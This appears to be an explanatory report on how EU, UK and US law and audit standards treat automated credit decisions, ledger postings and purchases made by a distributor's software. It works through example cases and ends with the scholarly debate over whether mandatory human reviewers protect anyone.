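The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't start until the European Parliament has also agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until a reform passes.

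### Looser rules in the UK and California

The UK has moved away from a general ban on significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* says the restriction now covers only significant decisions based at least partly on special category data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. People can still contest other significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention in them.

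The new UK rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. The UK regulator published draft guidance on them in March 2026, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for further legislation that defines the word.

California has a more detailed definition. Its rules on automated decision technology cover significant decisions about consumers, including lending decisions, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), a statement from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that the final version applies only if the technology decides without human involvement.

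Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who sees only a score and an "approve" button fails the second condition, and one who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score probably fails the third.

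### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not software that reorders valves. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, among other things, to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, bring the system to a safe halt, and remain aware of automation bias.

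Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to approve each decision. A credit system could refuse applicants on its own and still comply if trained staff monitor it and can reverse its decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal, so a company that has built the required stop button has met only part of its obligations.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030.) A company that keeps changing its model may lose that exemption.

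### Refusing credit to a workshop

Suppose a workshop owner who trades under their own name asks the distributor for a €1,000 credit limit. The model puts the chance of repayment at 0.70, and the rule layer refuses anyone below 0.80. Whether the software may send that refusal by itself depends on where the owner lives:

| Place | Can the software refuse alone? | What the owner can ask for |
|---|---|---|
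| EU | Only under one of the three exceptions | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |
| UK | Usually, if it uses no special category data | Much the same safeguards |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, after giving notice | Information about the decision and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |
| Elsewhere in the US | Generally yes | Written reasons, if the owner asks within 60 days |

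The last row reflects the federal rules on trade credit, which also apply in California and are the same whether a person or a program refuses the credit.

In the EU, the distributor could claim that automation is necessary for the contract, but European data-protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Having people review 200 refusals a month, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours and cost €1,200, so the distributor can hardly argue that people couldn't do it.

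It would do better to let the software approve good applicants and send every proposed refusal to a clerk. Automating an approval can more plausibly speed up a contract the owner wants than automating a refusal can. Even at half an hour each, the reviews would cost only €3,600 a month, and the clerk would have time to read the workshop's accounts, call a supplier who has given it credit before, and ask the owner about a late payment. The clerk also needs the authority to approve the application and should record the reasons for the decision.

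If the distributor keeps automatic refusals and relies on consent, the owner must have a real choice, such as having a person decide instead. The distributor must also be able to explain the result. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the person can understand, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, the distributor might tell the owner that two late payments lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.70, and that the software would have approved the limit without them.

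### Internal control over the accounts

The main US law on entries about goods and money is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It applies to companies with securities listed in the US, so it would affect the distributor only if the distributor or its parent had such a listing. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

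The most serious finding is a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A material misstatement is an error large enough to matter to investors. A company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct.

This is a different test from whether the software makes good decisions. If it buys too many filters but the company records the filters and the debt correctly, the accounts are right. But posting routine repairs as long-term assets misstates the accounts by overstating profit. Suppose the distributor's software posts 1,600 invoices a day at an average of €1,500 and makes that mistake with 1% of them. The mistakes then overstate profit by about €24,000 a day. If the auditor considers €1 million material, uncorrected errors pass that level after 42 working days.

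Separation of duties is a basic protection. For example, a clerk who can add a supplier shouldn't also be able to pay it. Automation can undo this separation in places an auditor may not think to look. Anyone who can edit the rule table, replace the model file or change the approved-supplier list can in effect approve postings, even without approval rights in the ERP system.

Auditors can often test an ordinary automated control with one example of each kind of case, because the program treats the same case the same way every time. The auditing standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, lets auditors rely on an earlier year's test in some cases. To do so, they must confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

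That approach suits the distributor's rules but not its model. An auditor can submit an invoice for €5,000.01 and see whether the rule layer sends it to a person. But one correct prediction is little evidence that the next will be correct, and last year's test doesn't cover a model the company has since retrained. The auditor needs either evidence that the company compares predictions with results or a separate control that would catch the model's mistakes.

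### Evidence for one unreviewed posting

Suppose the auditor picks an €1,800 invoice that the software posted without review. These are the things the auditor would probably ask for:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who allowed the software to post invoices like this one? | A signed policy with the types of invoice and the value limit |
| Why did it post this one? | The decision log's entry, with the rule, model version and inputs |
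| Had anyone tested and approved those versions? | The change request, the test results and the names of the author and approver |
| Who could have interfered? | Lists of people and programs with access to the rules, model, supplier list and posting account |
| Was the invoice real and correctly recorded? | The invoice, order, delivery record and ledger entry |
| Would the company have noticed a mistake? | The results of its sample checks, including what staff did about the errors |
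| Is the list of automated postings complete? | A reconciliation between the log and the ledger |

The last request matters because an auditor can't select entries that are missing from the list being sampled. The auditor's own sample mainly tests whether the controls operated. It is too small to measure accuracy, because if 1% of postings are wrong, a sample of 25 will contain no errors 78% of the time.

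Saying that a person approved the decision would also be weak evidence. The auditor would want to know what the approver looked at and how they handled the exceptions. Timestamps showing 200 approvals in four minutes would count against the company.

COSO, a US committee of accounting and finance bodies, publishes the framework that most US companies use to assess their controls. In February 2026 it released guidance on generative AI, which covers automated transaction processing and autonomous task execution, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* explains that the guidance applies the framework's five parts, such as risk assessment and control activities. The guidance is not law, but the accounting firm EisnerAmper expects outside auditors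 to refer to it more often. EisnerAmper also advises companies to treat AI outputs as assertions that need validation. For the distributor, that would mean checking an agent's reading of an invoice total against the order before posting it.

The PCAOB's staff published an update on generative AI in July 2024, based on talks with audit firms and companies. It largely covered auditors' own use of the tools, which at the time was mostly for administration and research. The firms told the staff that people who use the tools remain responsible for their work. The update set no new requirements for companies whose software posts to the ledger, so it offers little guidance on the invoice above.

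### Banks and brokers

US banks have more specific guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced a framework from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks test a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and have it challenged by independent experts who have enough standing to force changes. Models bought from a vendor need the same scrutiny, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

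The guidance excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank's credit score would therefore count as a model, while a rule that sends every new customer to a clerk would not. A threshold is harder to classify, because it does have a statistical theory behind it if the bank derived it from error rates and expected losses, as the distributor did with its 0.975. Treating the score and the threshold as one system is safer, because a sound model can still do harm if the rule applies its output wrongly. The Federal Reserve makes a similar point about models that banks misapply.

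Generative and agentic AI are also outside the guidance because they are new and changing quickly, but banks are still expected to control them. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't be criticized just for departing from it. Regulators can act, however, if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

By contrast, the SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, binds brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

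The rule requires hard blocks before an order leaves. It doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would be unworkable at the speed of modern trading. The rule is a better model than Article 22 for software that makes thousands of small purchases a day.

### The order for 1,200 filters

The order for 100 cases of filters doesn't affect anyone's data rights, so the first legal issue is whether it binds the distributor even though no person saw it. It very probably does. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two companies' programs form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms.

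A mistake may not be enough to void a contract made by software. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2 sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. Because both sides had used programs, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that he hadn't knowingly set out to exploit a mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, and a court might reason differently about a learned model.

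The filter supplier charged its normal price, so the distributor would have an even weaker argument. The distributor might do better if a sales clerk at the supplier had realised the quantity was a mistake and kept quiet.

An auditor would see the case differently, because the control failed even though the ledger is correct. The software entered €18,000 when the rule layer had approved €1,500. The same fault in the invoice software could produce a false figure. Although the supplier took the filters back, the auditor would want to know how many other entries had exceeded what the rule layer approved, and the company would need to answer from its records.

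### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green made the best-known case against mandatory review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The earlier evidence on reviewers gives this claim a good deal of support.

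Green's second, more serious objection is that a review requirement can make a faulty system look safe enough to use, then shift the blame for its mistakes onto a junior official who had little power over it. Walter, an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise complains that many people see oversight as "a panacea". Article 14 of the AI Act shows how modest a legal duty can be, since a reviewer who is aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it.

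Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say through a democratic process. If the evidence was poor, adding a reviewer would not make the system acceptable.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give the best reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), although they share many of Green's worries. They point out that besides catching errors, a person in an automated system can explain a decision, treat the affected individual with respect, slow a process down, or take responsibility for the result. A reviewer who catches few errors may therefore still be worth having. They argue that lawmakers should specify which job they want done and make sure the person has the time, information and authority to do it.

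Michigan's fraud cases partly support this reply, since speaking to claimants revealed some errors that staff had missed. The right to contest a decision works the same way, because the person who objects brings information that the software and the first reviewer didn't have. It would be a mistake to remove that right because routine approval works badly.

But the right helps only those who use it. Suppose 30 of the distributor's 200 refused workshops would have paid, and three of those 30 object. Even a perfect appeal process would then leave 27 errors uncorrected, and the company would need its own random checks to learn about them.

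Green has the stronger argument on routine approval. A law that requires a person to look at every case, without evidence of what that person catches, can cost a lot and protect almost nobody. California's definition improves on this by ruling out a clerk who only presses a button. But a clerk could understand the score, read the whole file, have full authority to change the result, and still miss every wrong refusal. That would count as human involvement under California's definition, because none of its three conditions requires the company to measure how many errors the clerk finds.
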